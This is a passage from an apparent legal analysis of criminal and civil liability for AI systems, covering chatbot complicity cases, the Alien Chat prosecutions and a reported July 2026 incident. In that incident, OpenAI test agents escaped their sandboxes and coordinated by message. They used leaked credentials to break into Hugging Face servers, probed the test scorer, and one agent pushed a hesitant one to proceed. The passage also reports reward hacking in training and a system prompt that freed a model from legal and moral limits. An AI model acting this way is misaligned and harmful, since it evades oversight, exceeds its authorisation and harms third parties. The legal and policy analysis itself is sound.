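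Walters could not get punitive damages because he had not first asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, as Georgia law required. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so a plaintiff with a small loss usually cannot win large punitive damages.

Vicarious liability for a model's "torts" would not automatically lead to punitive damages. A model is not an officer, director or managing agent, so a California plaintiff would still have to prove what the humans in charge knew. Some states let juries award punitive damages against an employer for any employee's malice on the job, and a court there might extend that rule to models.

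### The neighbour case

The man commits battery in all three versions, because he means to hurt the woman when he attacks her. American courts generally do not accept a delusion as a defence to battery, so he is liable even in version 1. The developer in that version did not want her hurt or know of her, and knowing in general that its model feeds some users' delusions would not amount to intent. In version 2, the model is most clearly an instrument, and the man is the only intentional wrongdoer. In version 3, a human friend who supplied the plan hoping that he would use it could share liability for the battery. Vicarious liability would make the firm that ran the chatbot liable for the model's equivalent conduct, and the scope objection would be fairly weak, since the firm deployed the chatbot to give advice. But the woman would first have to show that the model was aiming at her injury.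 Under present law she would probably have to rely on negligence and product liability against the firm, and could seek punitive damages only if its managers knew that the model volunteered such plans and left it running.

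## When does a developer whose model helped a criminal share in the guilt?

A user who gets an AI model to carry out a crime is as guilty as if he had done it himself. The model's developer is much harder to convict. In most American states, the developer shares in the guilt only if somebody at the firm wanted the crime to succeed. Knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough. Florida has been investigating since April 2026 whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility for a mass shooting. Courts in China have jailed several developers, whose written instructions to their models made their intentions unusually easy to prove.

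### The user and the innocent instrument

In *R v Michael* (1840), an English mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, just as if she had given the dose herself, because neither the nurse nor the five-year-old knew what was in the bottle. Lawyers call such people innocent agents or instruments. The *Model Penal Code* has the same rule for anyone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the criminal act.

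A model is not a person, so prosecutors hardly need the rule. As in intentional tort, the model counts as the user's tool, so a man who tells an AI agent to empty his aunt's bank account has stolen her money even if the agent worked out most of the steps. (An agent that commits a crime nobody asked for raises a separate problem.)

Some offences require a second person. A user cannot conspire with a chatbot, because conspiracy is an agreement between people. Solicitation usually means asking another person to commit a crime, so a man who asks a chatbot to arrange a killing may not have committed solicitation. If the chatbot refuses, a prosecutor would probably have to charge him with attempted murder and show that he had taken a substantial step towards the killing.

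In the best-known AI cases, the user committed the violence himself and the model gave him advice or encouragement. Only the people behind the model could share his guilt, and the law of complicity determines whether they do.

### Knowing about a crime and wanting it

Complicity requires an act of assistance and a guilty state of mind. The assistance can be slight. In *State v. Tally* (1894), an Alabama judge learned that his brothers-in-law had set out to kill a man, and that someone had sent the man a telegram to warn him. The judge wired the telegraph operator not to deliver it. The Alabama Supreme Court held that he was an accomplice to the murder because he had made the killing easier, even if the man would have died anyway.

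This weakens OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT's information was available elsewhere. In a criminal case, that availability matters mainly as evidence of intent, since repeating facts from a public website is weak evidence that someone wanted a murder to happen.

The required state of mind is a much bigger obstacle for prosecutors. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a man sold forged banknotes to a buyer, who resold them to a third man. The seller must have expected the buyer to pass the notes on, but Judge Learned Hand held that he was not an accomplice to the third man's crime. An accomplice has to take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

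Knowing about a crime can sometimes be evidence of wanting it to happen. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the owner of a telephone answering service in Los Angeles knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, and a California appeals court held that this did not make him their co-conspirator. But the court said that a jury could infer intent if a supplier charged criminals inflated prices, sold something with no lawful use, or did an unusually large share of his business with them. It also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough to make a supplier a conspirator if the crime was serious, as when an answering service knowingly passes on messages about a ransom.

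States differ on what mental state makes a helper guilty. The *Model Penal Code* requires that the helper act with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. Washington State convicts a helper who knows his help will promote the crime. New York has a lesser offence, criminal facilitation, for someone who believes he is probably helping a person who intends to commit a crime.

Even under the broader rules, the helper must know something about a particular crime or criminal. A telephone company knows that some of its customers plan murders over the phone, but if that general knowledge made it an accomplice, hardly anyone could safely sell a useful service to large numbers of people.

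A firm might try to stay ignorant on purpose. During the Supreme Court argument in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, Justice Clarence Thomas imagined lending a gun to a friend who was a mugger, a murderer and a burglar, "not knowing and not wanting to know" what he would do with it. Twitter's lawyer, Seth Waxman, did not think this could be aiding and abetting, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. His answer seems too generous to the lender, since awareness of a high probability of a crime can count as knowledge.

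Still, this doctrine would rarely apply to a chatbot developer, because the chance that any given user will commit a crime is tiny, whereas Thomas's friend is very likely to commit one. It would be more likely to apply to a developer that deliberately ignored an alarming alert about one account.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, after prosecutors reviewed the chat logs of the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

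The announcement relies on Florida's statute on principals. Anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime is a principal in the first degree, and a court can punish him as if he had committed it himself, provided that someone committed or attempted it. The office's summary of this law covers the help but omits the helper's state of mind. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, the jury must find that the accused consciously intended the criminal act to be done, and that he did or said something intended to bring it about.

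The subpoenas suggest that prosecutors understand this problem. They asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on threats by users and cooperation with the police, along with the dates of any changes. They also asked for organisation charts and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. Those records would help to identify individuals and show what the company had told them to do.

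OpenAI gave much the same reply as in the civil suits. Its spokesperson, Kate Waters, also called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day, and said the company had contacted the police after the shooting to share information about the account (NPR, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*).

Uthmeier acknowledged that he was not certain whether OpenAI was criminally liable. On 1 June he filed a civil suit against the company (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In September, with the criminal investigation still under way, he said he would push for criminal penalties for companies whose AI products "aid or abet crimes", in the words of WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The request suggests that his office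 doubts the statute on principals is enough, though officials sometimes propose a new law only to make an existing one clearer. Prosecutors do not seem to have charged OpenAI by early December 2026.

### Whose knowledge would a prosecutor prove?

Uthmeier's comparison with a person assumes what prosecutors would have to prove. If one human adviser had answered all of Ikner's questions, a jury could infer that at some point he understood what they were for. If he then kept helping, the jury might well conclude that he wanted the shooting to happen. But if 20 librarians had each answered one question, probably none would be guilty. OpenAI may be closer to the librarians, because there is no public evidence that any human there read the conversations before the shooting.

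In American law, a corporation can commit crimes only through people. Since *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held a company responsible for crimes that its employees or other agents commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. For most serious crimes, the *Model Penal Code* would require that the board or a senior manager authorised the crime or recklessly tolerated it. Neither rule covers a model's conduct, because a model is not an employee and the third *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of the law on acting for others, rules out treating a computer program as an agent. A probe that found violent plans represented in ChatGPT's internal activity would therefore not prove that OpenAI knew about them.

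A prosecutor would have to look at what individual employees knew. A safety engineer might have known from tests that the model would answer questions about weapons and crowds. A manager might have known that flagged conversations often went unread, and a moderator might have seen one alarming message from a user she didn't recognize. None of them would have known that a student in Tallahassee was planning a shooting.

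Courts disagree about whether the government can prove a company's guilty knowledge by combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. A federal appeals court let the jury treat the bank as knowing the sum of what all its employees knew. It reasoned that a company could otherwise avoid liability by dividing up its work. But in a 2010 civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor, another federal appeals court refused to let the government prove guilty knowledge by combining innocent pieces of information from different employees.

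The first approach makes sense for a reporting duty, where the bank had to set up a system to put the facts together. It helps much less with complicity, because purpose, unlike knowledge, cannot be added up across employees. If none of ten employees wants a murder, combining their states of mind does not give the company that purpose.

There is stronger evidence of what identifiable people knew in the case of a February 2026 shooting in British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the alleged shooter months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but the person opened another account. NPR cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that staff were alarmed enough to consider telling the police, and that the company decided not to. If that is right, some employees suspected a particular user. But suspicion falls short of knowledge, and trying to cut the user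 off hardly suggests that staff wanted the attack to succeed. Failing to call the police also does not normally make someone an accomplice.

Manslaughter might suit Uthmeier's theory better. He told reporters he would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and at whether people knew such tragedies might happen and carried on for profit anyway. That describes recklessness rather than complicity. Florida's manslaughter statute covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", a serious disregard for human life, and does not require intent to kill.

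Prosecutors have brought such charges against companies before. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Everglades in 1996 and killed 110 people, a Florida prosecutor charged the maintenance contractor SabreTech with murder and manslaughter for mishandling oxygen canisters the plane was carrying. The firm pleaded no contest to one hazardous-waste offence. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started.

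In those cases, no killer stood between the company and the victims. Michigan juries did convict a school shooter's parents of involuntary manslaughter in 2024, but the parents lived with their son, had given him access to the gun and had ignored signs of his distress. To convict OpenAI, a jury would have to extend this reasoning to a company that had probably never heard of the gunman. That looks unlikely unless the subpoenaed records contain a warning about him.

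### The Supreme Court on companies whose customers do wrong

In three recent civil cases about companies that supplied wrongdoers, every U.S. Supreme Court justice agreed that the company should win. Civil aiding and abetting generally requires knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong. Criminal complicity usually requires at least as much, so the decisions also matter to prosecutors.

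*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a massacre at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American statute that allows suits against anyone who aids and abets terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", as quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Justice Thomas looked for conscious and culpable participation in the attack and found only general knowledge and a failure to act. The Nation's *The Supreme Court Has Decided Not to Break the Internet* notes that the family had not shown that the killer used the platforms or that ISIS received special treatment.

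Most of these reasons are weaker for a chatbot. Ikner used ChatGPT, and it composed answers to his questions, which is more than failing to remove something. Thomas also stressed that the platforms' algorithms recommended content without regard to its nature, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on the content of the request. OpenAI could reply that everyone gets a tailored answer, so Ikner received no special treatment. Its better argument is that, like Twitter, it had only general knowledge of misuse. If the complaint is that OpenAI failed to notice or report him, the decision protects it almost completely.

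In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government alleged that American gun makers aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers who supplied drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over other people's crimes, with an exception for makers that knowingly broke the law themselves. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico's complaint did not fit the exception because it did not identify particular illegal sales the makers had assisted. The makers mostly sold to wholesalers, not to the suspect dealers, and had no general duty to police those dealers. Mexico also pointed to guns with Spanish names and a military look, but those features also appealed to law-abiding buyers.

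The gun makers' case is probably the most useful of the three for a prosecutor to study, because Kagan's opinion drew heavily on the criminal law of aiding and abetting, including Learned Hand's test in *Peoni*. A chatbot developer would lack some of the gun makers' advantages. No wholesaler stands between ChatGPT and its users, and the Florida prosecutors can identify one crime and the messages that preceded it. But they would still have to show that OpenAI took part in the crime as something it wished to bring about, and indifference would not be enough.

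*Cox v. Sony* (2026) goes furthest in protecting suppliers. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally, and argued that Cox was responsible because it kept serving them. The court held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider "actively encourages infringement through specific acts" or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked this intent but thought the majority should have left room for other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting, according to the court archive Oyez.

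Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* suggests that the Cox ruling may matter for generative AI services. If courts applied it to violence, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would not be liable as long as it did not promote crime, even if it ignored repeated warnings about one user. Courts have good reasons not to go that far. The decision interprets copyright law, and ignoring a warning about a murder can do much more harm than ignoring one about copyright infringement. Cox also only carried files between its customers, whereas a chatbot writes the answer.

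Under all three decisions, suppliers can still be liable if they encourage the wrongdoing or build a service for it. A firm that removed a model's safeguards and sold the model to fraudsters would have little defense under any of them.

### The makers of Alien Chat

Alien Chat was a Chinese app that offered young people intimacy and emotional support from AI characters. Its makers connected it to a foreign language model and wrote a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model follows in every conversation. Police arrested two of the makers in April 2024 after users complained. By then the app had 116,000 users, including 24,000 who paid, and had collected about 3.63 million yuan ($520,000) in fees, according to *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026).

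In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted both of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Examiners had sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene. These involved 141 of the 150 users.

The defence argued that the users had steered the conversations. One defendant's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, said that his client had edited the prompt only to make the characters livelier and more emotional, and that the foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway. The court inferred intent from the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that it contained the phrase "explicit sexual content is allowed" and told the model that morality, ethics and law need not constrain it. Cao reports that the court found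 that the makers had repeatedly changed the prompt to make sexual conversations smoother, and that the model would not have kept producing obscene replies without those changes. The makers checked the characters' backgrounds but not the chats.

The prompt is good evidence of purpose, because humans wrote it for the model to follow. It does not fully answer the point about the foreign models. If the original model would have produced obscene replies in 25% of the same conversations, the prompt made only a small difference, though it would still show what the makers wanted. Zhou asked the court to arrange an experiment to test how the prompt affected the replies.

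Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, raised a different objection, arguing that the makers supplied a tool and at most helped users to generate pornography, and that it was questionable to punish the helpers when nobody had charged the users (South China Morning Post, *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026). This would be a serious problem for an American prosecutor too, because a person can generally be an accomplice only if someone else committed a crime.

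The Shanghai court avoided the problem by treating the makers as producers of the material rather than as helpers. According to Zhang, it gave two reasons. The first was that the makers had played the decisive part by training the AI to produce obscene content. This reasoning resembles the innocent-instrument rule, with the developer in the user's place. The second was that Chinese regulations treat AI services as the producers of the content they generate, and hold them responsible for it. This reason is much broader and could cover a company that had tried hard to prevent obscene replies.

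The appeal took most of a year. At a second hearing in May 2026, an expert chosen by the court testified on technical questions, including whether the model had obvious defects, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's report in 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the appeal court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material but left both sentences unchanged. The ruling is final, according to Beijing News's report in 刘's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026).

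The early reports do not give the appeal court's reasons for the change. The prosecutors had originally charged dissemination, and the first court had accepted that private chats were not dissemination. The appeal court may now regard sending an obscene reply to the one person who asked for it as dissemination.

A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, used similar reasoning against six people who had disabled a model's safeguards and sold access to pornographic chats and pictures. The court acknowledged that users chose the characters and typed the instructions, but held that they did so within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over the output. Their sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed, according to the legal newspaper 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026).

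Neither case would help Florida's prosecutors much. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse to help with violence, so its written instructions would probably be evidence for the defence. The Chinese reasoning is more relevant to a small firm that deliberately removes the restrictions from someone else's model. Such a firm could also be guilty under ordinary American principles if the result was a crime and its staff wanted customers to commit it.

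### The neighbour case

The man carries out the attack himself in all three versions, so the innocent-instrument rule adds nothing to the case against him. His delusion in version 1 might support an insanity defence, but the chatbot's agreement with it would not excuse him by itself. The developer is not an accomplice in that version, because nobody at the firm knew of the attack or wanted it. In version 2, the chatbot's answer helped him, and under *Tally* even slight help can count, but he had hidden his purpose and the developer again lacked the necessary state of mind. A human adviser would be in most trouble in version 3, since a friend who offered the plan hoping that the man would use it would be an accomplice. But the model's offer of the plan does not mean that anyone at the firm had that hope. If managers knew that the model volunteered violent plans and left it running, a prosecutor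 could try a charge based on recklessness, but would have to persuade the jury that the firm, as well as the man, caused the woman's injuries.

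## Who is responsible when an AI agent breaks the law and nobody asked it to?

If no human wanted or expected an AI agent to do something criminal, current American law probably holds nobody criminally responsible. The agent is not a legal person, and most serious offences require a guilty state of mind that no human had. The firm behind the agent can still face civil claims for carelessness or for misleading the public. California brought similar claims against OpenAI in November 2026, after hundreds of the company's agents broke into another firm's computers during a test.

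### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate them from the internet and each other, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident mainly involved an internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

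Some of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the exercises that came up when the agents began leaving each other messages. The agents were not supposed to be able to do this. They also got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used leaked credentials and unknown security flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and downloaded four private collections of code. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets.

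Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face thought the intruders were looking for the answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that most were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check whether they had found them in the intended way. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

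METR's explanation is probably better, since its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, although they relied on AI tools to go through most of them. But the difference matters little in law, because a student who breaks into an office to learn how an exam is marked has still broken in, just like one who does it to steal the answers.

It matters more that some agents recognised they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, until a fellow agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. KQED pointed out that OpenAI's staff had told the agents to hack, but had not told them to break into another company's servers.

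OpenAI's training may nevertheless have encouraged this behaviour. In one training exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to copy the original, and received a high reward. An employer can make a similar mistake with a bonus scheme. Wells Fargo's sales targets led its staff to open millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, and in 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. Those employees knew what they were doing, and the law could attribute their guilt to the bank. When similar pressure leads an AI agent to commit a similar wrong, there may be no guilty employee.

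Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and an Anthropic model attacked a real software project in a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

### Did anyone commit a computer crime?

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It covers practically any computer connected to the internet. A human who did what the agents did would almost certainly be guilty, because finding someone's password online does not give a person permission to use it.

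The staff who ran the test are in a different position because of the word "intentionally". When Congress put that word into this part of the statute in 1986, the Senate committee explained that the forbidden conduct must be the person's "conscious objective". In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student had released a self-copying program that crashed many computers. He had not meant to do damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI's staff also started software that did more than they intended, but they meant it to attack practice targets inside OpenAI's own systems.

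OpenAI does not clearly meet the test either, because if none of its staff meant to target Hugging Face, the company has no purpose that can be attributed to it. Another federal statute punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. That would cover an engineer who sent agents to rob a competitor, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have done anything like that.

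Staff did have warnings, however. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. The responders took the service offline and fixed several weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, but adds that the leaders handling the July incident had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages.

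That history is useful evidence of negligence and perhaps of recklessness. It falls well short of showing intentional access to Hugging Face, because the alerts were about OpenAI's own systems and the internet in general.

The technical report describes incidents that more closely resemble the later attack. On 13 and 26 May, agents used strangers' leaked credentials on Hugging Face itself. If an engineer had noticed this at the time and restarted the same agents without closing the route they used, that would have been reckless, but the CFAA would probably not cover it. The statute mentions recklessness only for damage that follows intentional access. If the engineer had been practically certain that the agents would break in, a prosecutor could argue that this certainty amounts to intent, though the committee's explanation supports the opposite reading.

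A prosecutor's best case would be against an engineer who discovered the break-in on 11 July and let it continue to see how far the agents would get. A jury could infer that the engineer wanted the agents to have the access. There is no public sign that this happened. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which cites Reuters.

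The CFAA also lets some victims sue for their losses, but Hugging Face would have to show that the defendant violated the statute. Congress expressly ruled out CFAA suits over the negligent design of software, which is roughly the complaint Hugging Face would want to make.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its conduct is a public nuisance. It does not accuse OpenAI of a computer crime, and neither claim requires proof that anyone intended the attack.

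The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is unusually broad in this law, and the state need only show that the public was likely to be deceived, even if the company believed what it said. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua.

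A practice is "unlawful" under this statute if it breaks some other law, so the state might still have to prove intent. If it relied on the CFAA, for example, it would have to prove intentional access. The deception theory avoids this problem, so it is probably the safer part of the case.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the community shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for promoting it for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. If the court applies that standard to OpenAI, Bonta may have to prove that the company knew of the hazard, but not that it wanted anyone to be hacked. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

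OpenAI could reply that lead paint was in many homes, while this was an attack on one company. The other incidents would help the state answer that argument. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information, and that the danger extends to any computer connected to the internet. A court may still hesitate to treat the risk of future hacking as an interference with a public right.

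Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties against the two defendants would total only $400,000. But courts can count each time a company made a misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. An order controlling how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than either amount.

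OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The point about other labs is a reasonable objection to suing only OpenAI, but a weak defence, because a whole industry can be careless. It also does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own oversight. As of early December 2026, the court does not seem to have ruled on either claim.

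### When the firm has sold nothing

Strict product liability may not apply to an incident like this, because it covers firms that sell or otherwise distribute a product. The main model in the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify, but OpenAI was running it in its own test, without the safeguards in the customer version. Similarly, if a carmaker's engineer hits a pedestrian while testing a prototype, the pedestrian would ordinarily sue for negligence.

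Similarly, under the new European directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The EU's Court of Justice read the equivalent defence in the old directive narrowly in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital authority had made a fluid for use in its own hospitals, and the fluid ruined a kidney meant for a transplant. The authority was liable even though it had never sold the fluid. But the patient had come to the hospital for treatment, whereas Hugging Face had not asked OpenAI's agents for anything. Hugging Face could not use the new directive anyway, because it compensates only human beings.

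That leaves negligence, and the evidence of breach is fairly strong. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails in its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe, so the company already had a precaution that would have helped. OpenAI had a good reason to stop the models from refusing, since testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to, but it had much less reason to leave the agents without close monitoring.

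Hugging Face's difficulty would be that negligence law usually bars claims for purely financial loss. Much of its loss was presumably the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court applied that bar to businesses that lost income because of a gas leak. Hugging Face could reply that the agents had tampered with its own servers, but it is uncertain how far a court would treat that as property damage.

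Another possibility is the rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). Water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the House of Lords held him liable without proof that he had been careless, because he had kept something on his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped. American courts apply a later version of this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. An agent that escapes from a sandbox fits the old case rather well, but the modern rule generally covers physical harm. It would therefore apply more readily to an escaped agent that shut down a hospital's equipment than to one that copied a company's code.

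### Whom would a prosecutor charge?

English law has much the same gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, warned in its July 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law* that autonomous AI systems may cause some harms for which no person is liable. One reason is that many offences require intention, knowledge or recklessness, and the people behind a system may have had none of these. The commission raised the possibility of giving AI systems some form of legal personality but did not recommend it.

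Britain has dealt with a similar problem for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and a company that has accepted responsibility for the car in advance faces fines and other sanctions. This works without a guilty mind because everyone knows beforehand which company is responsible. It would be harder to copy for general-purpose agents, which do many things for many people.

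The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three ways of assigning criminal liability in a 2010 article, *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*. One treats the system as an innocent instrument of the programmer or user, like the child who gave the laudanum in *R v Michael*. This works well if a programmer writes software to make a factory robot burn the building down at night, but it does not fit the Hugging Face case because nobody was using the agents to attack the company.

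Hallevy's next model extends the rule on natural and probable consequences. In some places, if two men plan a robbery and one shoots a guard, the other can be guilty of the killing because it was a foreseeable result of the robbery. Hallevy imagines an automatic pilot that a programmer has instructed to protect its mission. The human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, and the system treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him. If the programmer had been planning some other crime, Hallevy would hold him responsible for the killing too. If the programmer was merely careless, he would be guilty only of an offence that requires no more than negligence.

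OpenAI's staff were not planning any crime, so only the negligence part of Hallevy's rule could apply to them. The CFAA has no offence of negligently letting software break into a computer, so the rule would change the result only if a legislature created one.

Under his last model, a court would convict the AI system itself if it carried out the forbidden act with the required mental state. He points out that the law already punishes corporations, and he adapts the sentences, with deletion replacing the death penalty and a period out of use replacing prison. The agents' written reasoning might give prosecutors better evidence of awareness than they have against many human hackers. But it is hard to see what a conviction would achieve. The defendants would be about 700 agents, most of them short-lived copies of one model, and many had stopped running before OpenAI knew about the attack. OpenAI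 then quarantined the research model without a trial.

### Is there any point in punishing an AI system?

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch take the idea of punishing AI itself seriously but finally reject it. They focus on what they call hard AI crime, in which a system does something that would be criminal if a human did it, and no human is to blame for it. An early case came close in 2014, when a Swiss art group gave a program a weekly budget to buy random items from an online black market and it bought some ecstasy pills. The police seized the exhibit, but prosecutors brought no charges.

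Abbott and Sarch's case for punishing an AI depends mostly on how the punishment would affect people. A conviction would publicly condemn the act and recognise that the victim was wronged. If the sentence destroyed a valuable system, its owners would also have a reason to be more careful. The obvious objection is that a machine cannot deserve punishment, because it lacks the capacities that make humans blameworthy. Abbott and Sarch do not think this objection is decisive, and like Hallevy, they point to corporations.

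Abbott and Sarch are more worried about the drawbacks of punishing an AI system. The law might have to treat the system as a person, which could lead to claims that it has rights. Convicting it could also draw attention away from humans who should have prevented the harm. They therefore prefer smaller changes, such as new offences for people who handle AI systems carelessly, a designated person who must answer for a system, and broader civil liability.

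This seems right for the Hugging Face case. If the purpose of destroying a model is to make its owner careful, a court can fine the owner without trying the model. American criminal law already punishes some kinds of carelessness. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a railway supervisor in Alaska went to prison after a contractor's digger ruptured an oil pipeline while he was off duty at home. The Clean Water Act makes negligent pollution a crime, so prosecutors did not have to show that he wanted or expected the spill. A similar offence for AI testing could cover people who ignored repeated warnings that their agents were escaping, though prison for an ordinary lapse would be harsh.

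### Duties for agents that are not persons

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. They are particularly worried about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal to their users that they would commit crimes on request. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law, at least where the stakes are high, and they consider duties under criminal and constitutional law the most important.

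An AI agent could have a legal duty even if nobody can fine or imprison it. The duty would set a standard for the agent's conduct, and humans would bear the consequences when the agent failed to meet it. For example, a government could refuse to use any agent until the developer had shown that it reliably obeys the law. The agent would not need to own property, have rights or stand trial.

If the law gave AI agents a duty not to hack, they would have breached it at Hugging Face even if no human violated the CFAA, and a legislature could impose consequences on the firm for that breach. Some American bills apply a related test, based on whether the conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it.

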